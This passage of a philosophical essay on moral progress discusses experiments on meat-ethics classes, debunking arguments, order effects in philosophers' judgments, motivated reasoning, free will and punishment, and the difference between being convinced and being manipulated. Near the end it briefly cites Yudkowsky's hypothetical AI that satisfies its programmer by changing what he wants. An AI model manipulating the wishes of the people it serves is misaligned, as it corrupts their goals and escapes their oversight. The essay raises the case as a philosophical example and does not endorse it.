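The researchers had a standard for improvement. They chose meat partly because most philosophers who write about it think that typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. Readers who accept this view can count the change as progress. But every group read an article on one side of the question and heard the other side only in discussion. To find out whether students were responding to the quality of the argument, researchers would have to give another group an equally readable but worse argument for eating meat and see whether those students bought more meat.

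Reading an argument did not always move students towards its conclusion. The charity groups in the first study read an article in which Singer argues that people should give money to save lives instead of spending it on luxuries. Afterwards they were less inclined to avoid expensive luxuries than the students who had read about meat. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest that the charity students may have resented the challenge, or may have seen more clearly how much they would have to give up.

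### Does the effect last?

In the first study, the fall in meat purchases showed no sign of fading over several weeks, but the receipts covered little time beyond that. In the second, the campus closed during the COVID-19 pandemic before Schwitzgebel and colleagues could follow students for a year or more.

The economist Andrew Jalil and two colleagues had run a similar experiment at Occidental College. Some economics classes heard a talk about the effects of meat on the climate and on health. The share of their meals containing meat fell from about 58 to 54 per cent, then slowly returned to roughly its earlier level by the end of the year. But in a 2023 article in *Nature Food*, the same economists reported that such a talk reduced students' meat consumption for three years, so it remains uncertain how long these effects last.

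Leaflets seem to have less effect than classes. In *Changing Hearts and Plates*, Haile, Jalil and colleagues (2021) gave randomly chosen students at a college a pamphlet about animal welfare that argued for a vegan diet, and tracked about 200,000 meals over two academic years. They found no significant long-term effect overall. Within the semester, men ate slightly less poultry and fish (2.4 percentage points) and women slightly less beef (1.6 points), but both effects were gone after two months. With this much data, they could rule out all but a small overall effect. Students who said they had been thinking more about how people treat animals were among those who ate less meat that semester.

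More information does not always help either. The review *Interventions targeting conscious determinants of human behaviour* describes a trial in which 974 people got access to a website with reasons to eat less beef and advice on how to do it. Eight weeks later, the website group had not cut down on beef, while a comparison group of 970 people who had not seen it had.

A class can give the same reasons as a pamphlet, but it also makes people spend an hour with the argument and lets them raise objections and hear the answers. This could explain why the classes did better, as could the company of other students considering the same change.

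### Arguments and public opinion

None of this shows whether arguments change whole societies, but a 2019 article in *Nature Human Behaviour* by Pontus Strimling and colleagues offered evidence that they do. The researchers asked Americans which kinds of argument, such as those about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity, could support each side of a moral question. They then compared the answers with 44 years of polls on 74 moral issues. Positions with a bigger advantage in arguments about harm and fairness were more popular among liberals. They also gained support over time among both liberals and conservatives, and gained it faster when the advantage was bigger.

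Their explanation is that nearly everyone cares about harm and fairness, while mainly conservatives are also moved by loyalty, authority and purity. To see how this could work, suppose that arguments about harm and fairness have a force of 0.6 for same-sex marriage and 0.2 against it, and that all other arguments have a force of 0.1 for it and 0.3 against. Liberals respond only to harm and fairness, so the total force is 0.6 for and 0.2 against. Conservatives respond to everything, so for them it is 0.7 for and 0.5 against. If x is the share of a group in favour, F the force for and A the force against, we can write

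yearly change in x = 0.1 × [F × (1 − x) − A × x].

The first term represents opponents who are won over, and the second represents supporters who are lost. If 20 per cent of each group are in favour at the start, about 51 per cent of liberals and 48 per cent of conservatives will be in favour after ten years. Support eventually settles at F/(F + A), which is 75 per cent for liberals and 58 per cent for conservatives.

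In this simplified model, opinions move because one side has more arguments that appeal to almost everyone, even though nobody changes their mind about which considerations matter. That would explain why opinion on gay rights moved so much faster than on other issues, which Hanson's wealth theory does not obviously explain. It also fits the slower change on abortion, where both sides can appeal to harm.

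Still, Strimling and colleagues asked people about the arguments recently, after most of the changes had happened. People who have come to accept gay marriage may find it easier to think of arguments from fairness in its favour. In that case, the arguments would come to mind because the position is popular, rather than having made it popular. And even if arguments about harm do change opinions, they don't necessarily improve them. In the simplified model, a false claim about harm changes opinions as much as a true one, provided people believe it.

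### The case for not knowing

Rehren and Blunden (2024) argue that we have no idea whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. They mean direct effects, where many people reason their way to better views and society's views improve as a result. They set aside indirect effects, where a few people reason well and others follow them because of prestige, law or conformity. Britain's protection of crabs might be an indirect effect, since a small group reviewed the evidence and ministers acted on it.

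Rehren and Blunden say that defenders of reasoning rely on two lines of argument. The general line is that reasoning often changes moral beliefs, so it probably caused some of the great changes in history. Rehren and Blunden focus on Kumar and Campbell, who say there is plenty of evidence that consistency reasoning changes people's opinions but cite only three papers. All three are about order effects, in which people judge the same case differently depending on which case they read first.

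In one of these studies, Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman asked people about killing one person to save five. In some scenarios the killer pushes the victim, and in others the victim dies as a side effect of flipping a switch. Participants were more likely to rate the two kinds of scenario alike if they had read about pushing first. Campbell and Kumar think the natural explanation is that participants saw no relevant difference between the cases and made their judgments consistent.

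Rehren and Blunden reply that psychologists have other explanations and have tested some of them. Reading the first case might give people new evidence about the second, or draw their attention to a causal structure that they then look for in the second. Nobody has tested whether consistency reasoning explains the effect better. The effect is also small, about half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas a person who stops supporting slavery has reversed their opinion. And we may learn little from trolley cases about how people come to think about race or gay rights.

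Even if consistency reasoning did explain order effects, these effects would be poor evidence of improvement. Two people can reach different verdicts on the same pair of cases because they read them in a different order. Both would have become more consistent, but at least one would not have reached the best answer.

Small effects might add up if people reason often and the changes last. Rehren and Blunden know of no good evidence on either point. Some field evidence shows that moral attitudes can change for months, but reasoning may not be the cause. In 2016, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla reported that ten-minute doorstep conversations had reduced Miami voters' prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Canvassers had asked voters to remember a time when someone judged them for being different, and to compare it with what transgender people go through. This comes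 close to consistency reasoning. But in later experiments, Kalla and Broockman found that exchanging personal stories was essential and that arguments alone did little.

Kumar and Campbell argue from historical cases that people learned more about women's abilities or the harm done by racism, saw that their views were inconsistent, and changed them. Rehren and Blunden object that this explanation requires the same individuals to have improved both their factual beliefs and their moral views. Suppose that in a town of 100 people, 40 correct a false belief about women and 40 come to support equal pay. These could be the same 40 people or two groups with no one in common. Polls taken before and after would give the same results in either case, but reasoning from the new facts could have changed someone's moral view only if the groups overlap.

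Historians would also need to show that the factual beliefs changed first. People who make friends across racial lines tend to be less prejudiced, but perhaps they make those friends because they were already losing their prejudice. Something else may also have caused both changes. Growing prosperity, for example, could make people more curious about other groups and more generous towards them.

Even if the facts came first and changed people's moral views, they might not have done so through reasoning. Someone who learns how a group suffers may change their view out of sympathy or shame, without comparing any cases. Research suggests that contact between groups reduces prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and increasing empathy, and less by increasing knowledge. Rehren and Blunden conclude that the specific line can't be pursued for now, because nobody has the data it would need. They are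 more hopeful about the general line, since researchers could still study consistency reasoning directly.

They go too far, however, when they say that the evidence shouldn't change our opinion at all. The evidence they examine is what defenders of reasoning cite, and it doesn't include the meat-ethics classes. Those classes dealt with a real moral question outside the laboratory, and reading and discussion changed many students' opinions even without the film. This should make us somewhat more confident that reasoning can change moral views on a large scale, though nobody has separated the effect of the arguments from the influence of classmates.

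Kumar and the philosopher Joshua May give a different reply in a chapter on moral reasoning and moral progress for the *Oxford Handbook of Metaethics*. They think pessimists often attack a caricature of reasoning. They count social proof, which means treating other people's opinions as evidence, as a form of reasoning alongside reasoning from principles and from consistency. By that standard, the students who pledged after a classmate did may have been reasoning too. In their view, reasoning contributes most to progress among people who trust and respect one another.

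Rehren and Blunden treat conformity as a rival to reasoning, so the two sides partly disagree about whether relying on others' opinions counts as reasoning. Such reliance is sensible when others are likely to be right, and few people could work out all their moral views alone. But in a slaveholding society, a person who took their neighbours' opinions as evidence would have become surer that slavery was acceptable. If we count this reliance as reasoning, it is easier to show that reasoning changes moral views but harder to show that it improves them.

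## Learning where one's own moral views come from

Someone in a slaveholding society who noticed that they approved of slavery mainly because their neighbours did might trust their opinion less, even though they had learned nothing new about slaves. Some discoveries about where one's views come from give better reasons than others for changing one's mind.

### What people can find out

A person may discover a hidden motive, such as Betty's wish to impress her friend. They may also find that something irrelevant swayed them. Kumar and May (2019), in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, take an example from research on parole hearings by Shai Danziger and colleagues. Judges granted parole to about 65 per cent of applicants just after a meal and to almost none just before one. No judge would say that a prisoner deserves release because the judge has had lunch. (Critics have since pointed out that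 prisoners without lawyers, who do worse at these hearings, tended to come last before a break, so hunger may explain less than it seems to.)

The irrelevant influence can also be a general habit of thought. Suppose two people drive home equally drunk and one hits a child. Most people blame that driver more, although both behaved the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Moral Philosophy* describes experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery that trace this reaction to hindsight bias. Once people know an accident happened, they overestimate how likely it was, so they think the unlucky driver was more careless.

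Other discoveries concern where a view came from. Herodotus tells how the Persian king Darius asked some Greeks what payment would persuade them to eat their dead fathers, and they answered that none would. He then asked some Indians what would make them burn their dead fathers, as the Greeks did, and they cried out in horror. Presumably each group would have felt as the other did if it had grown up among them. G. A. Cohen noticed that most philosophers who had studied at Oxford in his day accepted a distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, while most who had studied at Harvard rejected it. He thought he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, but he still couldn't help accepting it. Some origins are older than any culture, such as the evolved disgust that may lead people to condemn incest.

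People can also be wrong about what kind of agents they are. Many believe that a murderer deserves to suffer because he could have chosen differently, whatever had happened in his brain and his past. If nobody can choose in that way, their view rests on a false factual premise, as Alfred's did before he found out about his robot puppy. Learning about a motive, an irrelevant influence or an origin instead raises the question of whether the person's conviction was ever evidence of anything, without showing that any premise was false.

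### The debunking argument

A debunking argument answers that question in the negative. Kumar and May give it a general form, which we can put like this:

1. A certain process is the main cause of a moral belief.
2. That process does not track moral truth.
3. So the belief is unsupported.

A process tracks the truth if it tends to produce a belief when the belief is true and not when it is false. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees doesn't track the temperature. It may happen to be right, but nobody learns the temperature by reading it. Anti-realists can use the argument too, because most of them think people can make moral mistakes, even if they disagree with realists about what a mistake is.

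Suppose Ann has no idea whether it is wrong to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save five people, so her credence that it is wrong is 0.5. She pictures the scene and has a strong intuition that it is wrong. She assumes she would be four times as likely to have this intuition if pushing were wrong as if it weren't, so her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1 and her credence rises to 0.8. Later she learns that she was equally likely to have the intuition either way. This means the intuition is not evidence either way, so her odds return to 1:1 and her credence to 0.5.

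Ann has no reason to lower her confidence that pushing is wrong any further. To conclude that pushing is probably permissible, she would have to learn that the intuition was more likely if pushing was permissible than if it was wrong. Kumar and May accordingly say that a successful debunking argument should make us withhold judgment, not deny what we used to believe. Someone who has other grounds for the belief need not even withhold judgment. If an independent argument had started Ann at 0.9, the intuition would have raised her confidence to about 0.97, and losing it would return her to 0.9.

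The process also has to be a main cause of the belief. Most moral beliefs have several causes, and a bad influence that contributes only a little does little damage. Suppose that when Ann's moral sense works properly, she has the intuition that an act is wrong in 80 per cent of cases where it is wrong and in 20 per cent of cases where it isn't. In some share of cases, which she can't identify, an irrelevant influence takes over and she has the intuition half the time, whether or not the act is wrong.

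| Share of cases the irrelevant influence decides | How many times likelier the intuition is if the act is wrong | Ann's credence after the intuition, starting from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.80 |
| One in five | 2.8 | 0.74 |
| Half | 1.9 | 0.65 |
| All | 1 | 0.50 |

This matters for Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's argument that framing effects, in which the wording or order of moral questions changes people's answers, make moral intuitions too unreliable to be trusted without other support. Kumar and May cite a review by Joanna Demaree-Cotton, who found that about 80 per cent of people's moral intuitions stay the same when researchers change the framing. If framing decides about one judgment in five, Ann is in the second row of the table. She should be slightly less confident than before, but she still has her reason for thinking that pushing is wrong.

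Arguments from disgust have a similar weakness. The philosopher Daniel Kelly points out that disgust evolved to protect us from germs and errs on the side of caution, and concludes that moral beliefs resting on it are unjustified. Experimenters have tested whether disgust affects moral verdicts by exposing people to something unrelated, such as a bad smell, before asking for their judgments. At most the verdicts become a little harsher. Kumar and May illustrate the size of the effect with an act that one group rates 5 out of 100 for wrongness and the disgusted group rates 15, so both groups think there is little wrong with it. When Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin combined the experiments and corrected for journals' preference for positive results, they found no significant effect. Disgust at the act itself may well have more influence, but it may also be a response to something that makes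 the act wrong.

In what Kumar and May call the debunker's dilemma, the processes that clearly fail to track moral truth seem to have little influence on most moral beliefs, while the highly influential ones don't clearly fail to track it.

### Debunking some moral beliefs, or all of them

Singer and Greene have used debunking arguments selectively, against moral beliefs that conflict with utilitarianism. Their main target is deontological intuitions, which condemn some acts even when those acts would have the best results. In the trolley cases, for example, most people would divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but would not push a man in front of it to save the five. Singer suggests that our ancestors could kill only at close range, so people evolved to be alarmed by pushing and hitting, but not by pulling levers. He thinks it makes no moral difference whether a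 way of killing was available a million years ago or became available only two hundred years ago.

Greene studied people's brains while they considered such cases. He attributes the reaction against pushing to a fast, automatic system in which emotion plays a large part. He compares this system to a camera's automatic setting, which works well in ordinary conditions but badly in unusual ones. Modern moral problems are often unlike anything our ancestors faced, so he thinks it would be a "cognitive miracle" if our instincts about them were reliable. He recommends relying on slower, utilitarian reasoning instead.

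In 2011 the philosopher Guy Kahane objected that arguments from evolution would discredit more than Singer wants them to. Evolution also gave us our dislike of pain and our concern for other people's welfare, and utilitarians need both. If an evolutionary origin discredits the intuition against pushing, it should also discredit the belief that suffering is bad. Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later replied that natural selection would hardly favour equal concern for strangers, so people must have reached that idea by reasoning. This may be right about impartiality, but a utilitarian also has to say what we should be impartial about, and the belief that suffering is bad has an obvious evolutionary explanation.

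To discredit some moral beliefs and spare others, a debunker has to say which causes of belief are morally irrelevant, and that is a moral judgment that can't be made from brain scans alone. Kumar and May accept this but don't think it makes selective debunking worthless, because they think the moral premise only has to be more plausible than the beliefs it is used to undermine. If research showed that unconscious associations lead people to judge black defendants more harshly, for example, we would conclude that those verdicts were unjustified, because we are more confident that race has no bearing on guilt than we are in any of the verdicts.

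Greene's moral premise is less secure. Although it is hard to believe that using one's muscles in itself makes a killing worse, Greene himself found that physical force greatly affects people's judgments only in combination with other features, above all when someone actively and intentionally harms a person as a means to an end. It is not obvious that those features are morally irrelevant, and the law treats battery as a distinct offence for much the same reasons. Kumar and May also doubt that automatic intuitions are as rigid as Greene supposes. They think such intuitions about autonomy and self-respect help people see what is wrong with slavery, whatever its effects on total welfare. The philosopher Peter Railton makes a similar point about the brother and sister who have sex. They came to no harm but took a serious risk, and people who condemn them may be responding to that risk without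 being able to explain it.

Sharon Street's argument, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), covers all our values at once. She begins from the claim that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. A realist must then choose between two accounts of how selection relates to independent moral truths:

- If selection had no connection with these truths, it pushed our values in directions that had nothing to do with them. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. We might have arrived, but only by an incredible coincidence.
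- If selection did lead us towards the truths, the realist has to explain why grasping them helped our ancestors reproduce. Street thinks there is a simpler explanation. People who saw a reason to look after their children had more surviving descendants, and this would have happened whether or not there was any independent truth about what we owe our children.

Street rejects realism, but she doesn't conclude that we should stop believing that cruelty is wrong. She holds that what is valuable depends on what creatures like us value. If she is right, evolution did not lead us away from the moral truth, because without evolution there would have been no valuing creatures for that truth to depend on.

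Some realists reply by pointing to moral convergence between people with different starting points. Kumar and May argue that nobody can say evolution fails to track moral truth without assuming something about what that truth is like. If moral truth includes something like the Golden Rule, then a process that made people care about fairness and one another's suffering did push them roughly towards the truth. They compare evolution to a parent who punishes a child whenever the child makes them angry. The child will learn something true if the parent gets angry at lying, stealing and hitting, even though this sounds like a bad way to teach morality.

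Street could answer that this only checks our values against more of our values. Katia Vavova has replied that if we may assume nothing about morality, we have no idea whether evolution pushed us towards the truth or away from it, and so no reason to think that we are mistaken. In the calculation, Ann could return to 0.5 because she had a starting point that didn't depend on the intuition. If every moral belief is under suspicion at once, nobody has such a starting point. Neither side seems able to win this exchange without arguments from elsewhere. Kumar and May grant that evolution may be a special problem for realists who think moral truth is entirely independent of how people think and feel.

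### Explaining a difference between two verdicts

Kumar and May are more hopeful about a narrower argument that uses experiments to support consistency reasoning. Psychologists rarely find out why someone holds a moral belief, but they can change one feature of a case and see whether people's judgments change. If the judgments change, that feature probably explains why people judge the two cases differently. If the feature is also morally irrelevant, at least one of the two judgments is unjustified.

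For example, Frank condemns dog fighting but not factory farming. Suppose he learns that he judges them differently only because he is familiar with dogs and not with pigs. Familiarity doesn't seem to matter morally, so he should treat the two practices alike. The discovery doesn't settle whether he should condemn both or accept both. That depends on which of his judgments has more independent support. If it is his judgment about dog fighting, he should change his mind about factory farming. The parole study has the same limit. Its figures could mean that hungry judges are too harsh, as journalists often inferred, but they fit equally well with judges being too lenient after eating.

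This kind of discovery could also help Giovanni, who saw no relevant difference between a child drowning nearby and a child starving far away. Experiments by Jay Musen suggest that people judge these cases differently because of physical distance alone. Few people think that distance matters in itself, so Giovanni has some evidence that he won't find a better reason to judge them differently. Without one, he would have to give up one of his two verdicts.

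Researchers can make a good reason look like a prejudice if they carelessly describe the feature someone is responding to. For example, someone who supports affirmative action for black applicants but not for white ones is probably responding to a history of mistreatment, or to the discrimination that applicants are likely to face, though they might seem to be responding to skin colour. Both the history and the likely discrimination could well be relevant.

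### Order effects in philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, found that the order of moral dilemmas affected philosophers' judgments about as much as other people's. Philosophers should be among the least affected if training and reflection can protect people from irrelevant influences. According to Schwitzgebel (2015), 73 per cent of philosophers who read about pushing before the switch rated the two acts as equally good or bad, compared with 54 per cent of those who read about the switch first.

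The order of the cases also seemed to affect whether philosophers accepted a general principle. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of achieving it. This would explain why one may divert the trolley but not push the man. *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (Schwitzgebel 2012) reports that 62 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine if they had read the switch case first, and 46 per cent if they had read the pushing case first. All of them had read the same cases before they were asked about the doctrine. When the order of a second pair of cases, about moral luck, was also varied, the figures were 70 and 28 per cent. For respondents with a doctorate who specialised or were competent in ethics, they were 62 and 29 per cent. Schwitzgebel suspects that many philosophers judged the cases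 first and then chose a principle to match.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate this order effect in their follow-up, *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half of them to think of arguments on both sides and of other ways to describe each case, and made them wait at least fifteen seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Across all participants, 45 per cent rated pushing and switching alike if pushing came first, and 24 per cent if it came second.

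In another part of the study, participants chose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 800 people. One would save 200 for certain, and the other had a one in four chance of saving everyone. On average each saves 200. When the options were worded in terms of how many would "die", 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, but only 32 per cent did when the wording was how many would "be saved". The figures for other academics were 83 and 43 per cent. Most of the philosophers said they already knew about this kind of framing effect, and those who said so were no less subject to it.

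Schwitzgebel's second study did not repeat an earlier finding that the order of the cases affected whether philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect. This time, 59 per cent accepted it when the switch case came first and 62 per cent when it came second, which is no clear difference. This weakens a reply that Schwitzgebel makes to Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood, who had raised the possibility, also mentioned by Rehren and Blunden, that people learn something from the first case. Schwitzgebel answered that experts would hardly learn anything new about such familiar cases, which is plausible. But he also relied on the earlier finding about the doctrine, because participants were asked about it only after they had all read every case.

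Regina Rini raised a different difficulty, which is that philosophers who know the trolley cases should remember what they think about them, whatever order the cases come in. Peter Singer, for example, wouldn't need to work out an answer about the drowning child, because he has been giving the same one for decades. Rini suspects that the philosophers who shifted had never formed a settled opinion, in which case the findings don't threaten those who have. But the philosophers who told Schwitzgebel and Cushman that their opinion was stable were affected by the order as much as the rest. Rini replies that people may call their opinions stable because it is embarrassing for a professional to admit otherwise.

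Most philosophers would probably have given the same answers in either order. Schwitzgebel accepts this, but thinks even a modest chance of instability is worrying when an argument depends on several judgments. If each of four judgments has an independent 20 per cent chance of being unstable, the chance that all four are stable is 0.8⁴, or about 41 per cent.

Philosophers may resist some influences on their moral judgments better than others. Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five moral scenarios, each with its own framing effect. In one scenario, Carl can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Laypeople were more inclined to say that Carl should make the noise if the question mentioned saving the swimmers than if it mentioned killing the fisherman. Philosophers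 showed no significant framing effect here, though they did on a version of the disease problem. Across all five scenarios, framing influenced both groups. The effect was somewhat smaller among philosophers, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Horvath and Wiegmann acknowledged that they had not corrected for testing several scenarios, and that the shark result might not survive a correction.

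They also found no sign of an effect that Kevin Tobia and colleagues had reported, in which philosophers seemed to judge an act differently depending on whether they imagined doing it themselves or watching someone else do it. A philosopher who reads about these experiments therefore can't yet tell which of their own intuitions to distrust. None of the researchers told participants how the framing had affected their answers and then let them reconsider. When a reader suggested this, Schwitzgebel thought it might reduce the order effect, but might also strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent.

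### Biased and content to be

Debunking arguments assume that people want to remove influences on their beliefs that have no bearing on whether those beliefs are true. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, found that people often don't want to when the influence is moral. Their experiments concerned factual beliefs that people think it good or bad to hold, rather than moral views themselves, but many moral verdicts depend on such beliefs.

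In two surveys, Cusimano and Lombrozo asked Americans about claims such as that God exists or that genetically modified food is safe. Participants said whether they believed each claim, whether their evidence favoured it, and whether believing it would make them a better or more helpful person. When participants thought that their evidence did not favour a claim, they still believed it 17 per cent of the time. For the fifth of beliefs with the highest moral value, the figure was 43 per cent, and people generally felt justified in holding these beliefs. Benefits to the believer, such as an easier life, made no clear difference once the researchers had allowed for moral value.

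They then tried to produce the bias in an experiment. Participants read about one of two real studies with very similar methods. One had found that black customers in restaurants tip less than white customers on average, and the other found no difference. Participants who learned of the racial difference rated the quality of that study at 3.49 on a seven-point scale, while those who knew only its methods and aims rated it at 3.84. Ratings of the other study hardly depended on whether people knew its result. Participants were aware of this bias, as those who had learned of the racial difference were the most likely to say that a concern about disrespect had influenced them. Across the whole experiment, 74 per cent said that this concern had influenced them by the right amount.

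In another experiment, 70 per cent of participants accepted the finding that black customers tipped no differently from others, and only 53 per cent accepted the finding of a difference. Participants had guessed beforehand that black customers tipped slightly less, so prior beliefs don't explain this. People usually think that others are more biased than they are themselves, but participants who rejected the unwelcome finding said that respect had influenced them as much as it influenced everyone else.

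These people accept that a moral concern helped cause their belief, and see no reason to revise it. Their position is partly defensible, because if a false belief about a group could do harm, it makes sense to want stronger evidence before repeating it or acting on it. The cook reasoned the same way when she decided to stun her crabs although she thought they probably couldn't suffer, but she didn't change her estimate of whether they could. Participants who rated a study's methods as worse because they disliked its result went further than caution requires, since the methods were the same whatever the researchers found.

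Betty would give up her feelings if she learned that they came from a wish to fit in, but she might not if they came from a wish to be kind. Cusimano and Lombrozo's results suggest that people are more willing to correct a selfish bias than one they are proud of, though their studies didn't test moral views in this way.

### Free will and punishment

Participants commonly believed some claims that they did not think their evidence favoured, including that people have free will. This belief also matters for punishment. Retributivists hold that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if their suffering does no good. Other people support punishment for its results, such as deterring crime and keeping dangerous people off the streets.

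In a 2004 article, Greene and the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen predicted that neuroscience would turn people against retribution. They accepted that it poses little threat to existing law, because courts mostly ask whether a defendant was rational, and many defendants plainly were. But they thought ordinary people support retribution because they believe that an offender's choice did not simply follow from causes outside his control. They imagined scientists who choose a man's genes and arrange his upbringing so that he will become a criminal. The man, Mr Puppet, commits a murder. He is rational and did what he wanted to do, but it seems unfair to make him suffer as an end in itself. Greene and Cohen argued that everyone is in his position, except that no scientists planned our genes and upbringing. As neuroscience makes the causes of behaviour easier to see, they expected people to accept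 this and to punish only to bring about good results.

Most philosophers would dispute the argument. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 59 per cent accepted or leaned towards compatibilism, the view that people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do. On this view, a person acts freely if they respond to reasons and nobody forces them, and discoveries about neurons don't change that. A compatibilist might say that Mr Puppet seems less guilty because other people manipulated him, not because his actions had causes.

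Ordinary people seem to believe both that someone can be morally responsible when earlier events cause all their decisions and that they can't. In 2007 Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every decision. When they asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible, 86 per cent of participants said no. They told other participants about Bill, who lives in that universe and burns down his house with his wife and children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these participants, 72 per cent said he was fully morally responsible. If people react like this to real crimes, they could accept everything neuroscientists tell them and still want murderers to suffer.

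Greene has also tried to debunk the wish for retribution directly. People who get angry at wrongdoers deter them, so natural selection could have produced the feeling that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if nobody does. Together, the two arguments could change the mind of the neighbour who favours execution because murderers deserve to die, though evidence about deterrence did not. If she accepted them, she would lose her reason for executing murderers. That would not give her a reason to release them, and she might decide, like the man next door, that the punishment should depend on what saves lives.

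The first experiments seemed to support Greene and Cohen. In 2014 Azim Shariff and seven colleagues, including Greene, reported that people with weaker belief in free will were less retributive, but no less supportive of punishment that prevents crime. In one experiment, participants recommended a prison sentence for an imaginary killer. Those who had first read a passage denying free will recommended sentences about half as long as those who had read something else. Students also became less retributive after a course in neuroscience.

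Less encouraging results came later, in 2017, when Andrew Monroe, Garrett Brady and Bertram Malle tried several ways of weakening people's belief in free will and found no effect on how much they blamed or punished wrongdoers. People did blame a wrongdoer less if they thought he in particular had been unable to choose, which is close to what courts already consider.

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Oliver Genschow and colleagues combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Texts and other methods of weakening belief in free will reduced it by only 0.29 standard deviations on average, enough to leave a typical reader with less belief in free will than about 61 per cent of people who hadn't read such a text. After correcting for small samples and unpublished failures, they found little evidence that this changed anything else, including attitudes to punishment. They also found little evidence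 that it increased cheating, although an earlier experiment had suggested it would.

The meta-analysis is strong evidence against the claim that one article about the brain will make people noticeably more lenient. It is a weaker test of Greene and Cohen's prediction that a whole society would change slowly. If support for retribution fell by 0.2 standard deviations for every standard deviation of belief in free will that people lost, a text that reduced belief by 0.29 standard deviations would reduce support for retribution by only 0.058. An experiment would need about 4,700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that small, far more than psychologists usually recruit. A neuroscience course lasts long enough to change people's beliefs more than a single text does, but students choose their own courses, and those who sign up to study the brain may already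 have been changing their minds about blame.

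## Being convinced and being manipulated

Psychologists have often tried to weaken people's belief in free will by giving them something to read. Many of us would object if they had used a drug instead, even if participants had ended up with the same opinion. Unlike a text, a drug can't give people reasons to change their minds. So to judge whether someone's new moral view is an improvement, we have to ask how they came to hold it.

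As the murder pill showed, a person's later approval doesn't make a change an improvement. Arbital adds that someone deciding whether to take the pill should not reason that the pill is good because murder will be all right once they have become a murderer. Yudkowsky (2008) explains the error in *The Meaning of Right*. When he asks whether an act is right, he is asking such things as whether anyone got killed and whether people are happy, and a pill that made him want to kill people would not change the answers.

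In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky compares two calculators. When someone enters 2 + 3, the first computes 2 + 3, so it can make a mistake. The second computes what it will itself display, so whatever it displays is correct, even 7. A person who counts a new moral view as better whenever they approve of it afterwards is like the second calculator, and can never discover an error.

The same problem affects less exotic changes. Carlsmith argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that self-ratification comes too easily. People who acquire new values can endorse whatever gave them those values, since it led them to pursue what they now think worthwhile.

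### Reasons and other means

As a first attempt, we could say that a person is convinced if they change their view because of considerations that bear on whether the new view is correct, and would have kept the old one if those considerations had been much weaker. A change of view caused by the pill meets neither condition. The same is true when a bad night's sleep makes someone judge more harshly, although nobody has manipulated them.

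Philosophers disagree about what manipulators do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes Irving, who has failed to persuade Tonya with reasons and turns to charm, guilt, nagging, or warnings that her friends will reject her. On one theory, manipulators bypass their target's reason, as people think subliminal advertising does. But Irving's warning works because Tonya thinks about it and understands what losing her friends would mean. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, but people usually notice when someone is nagging them.

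Others regard manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something the manipulator considers inappropriate. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, but argues that it fails too. The account awkwardly implies that a preacher who terrifies children with stories of hell isn't manipulating them if he thinks their terror is appropriate.

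Feelings make it harder to distinguish being convinced from being manipulated, because they sometimes help people appreciate reasons. Carlsmith describes Denny, who knows that $10,000 would save several lives if he gave it to a malaria charity, but is inclined to buy a grand piano. If he imagined those lives more vividly, he would give the money away. He would have learned no new fact, so we could call this an emotional trick. We could also say that he hadn't fully understood what he knew. But a piano dealer could play to him for an hour and make him want the piano again, and it isn't obvious why only the first experience should count as understanding.

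People can manipulate each other with true statements and good arguments. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing abortion. Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, doesn't mention some facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position, because she thinks they would mislead him. Everything she tells him is true, and she sincerely believes her conclusion. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and thinks it wrongs Bob, who would want to decide on all the evidence he considers relevant. Breakey would not say so if Anna had simply run out of time to mention the facts, or if Bob had good reason to expect a one-sided case, as customers do from a salesperson.

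We also can't ask people to leave each other's minds unchanged. In *Morality as Fixed Computation*, Yudkowsky imagines an AI system that aims to do whatever its programmer wants. It could succeed by making him want something easy to supply, such as iron atoms. But a rule against changing the programmer would also stop the system from talking to him, because talking to people changes them.

Even without a definition, we can look for signs that a change of view came about in the right way. Four tests seem promising, though each has counterexamples.

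### Agreeing to it beforehand

If approval afterwards is worthless, perhaps we should ask whether the person would have agreed to the process beforehand. Hardly anyone would agree to take the murder pill, but most people would agree to listen to an argument.

Whether people think they are being convinced or manipulated may depend on whether they know where the process leads. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, although it contains no falsehoods or direct errors of logic. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too may not want to read it. To her it looks like brainwashing, but if she read it, she would think it had shown her a more compelling vision of life. Her refusal doesn't settle which description is right, since a slaveholder might also refuse to spend an evening with an escaped slave if he knew he would come home an abolitionist.

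The test tends to protect people's existing views when they know the outcome. If they don't know it, they may agree to read novels in general, and this one will convert them with their consent.

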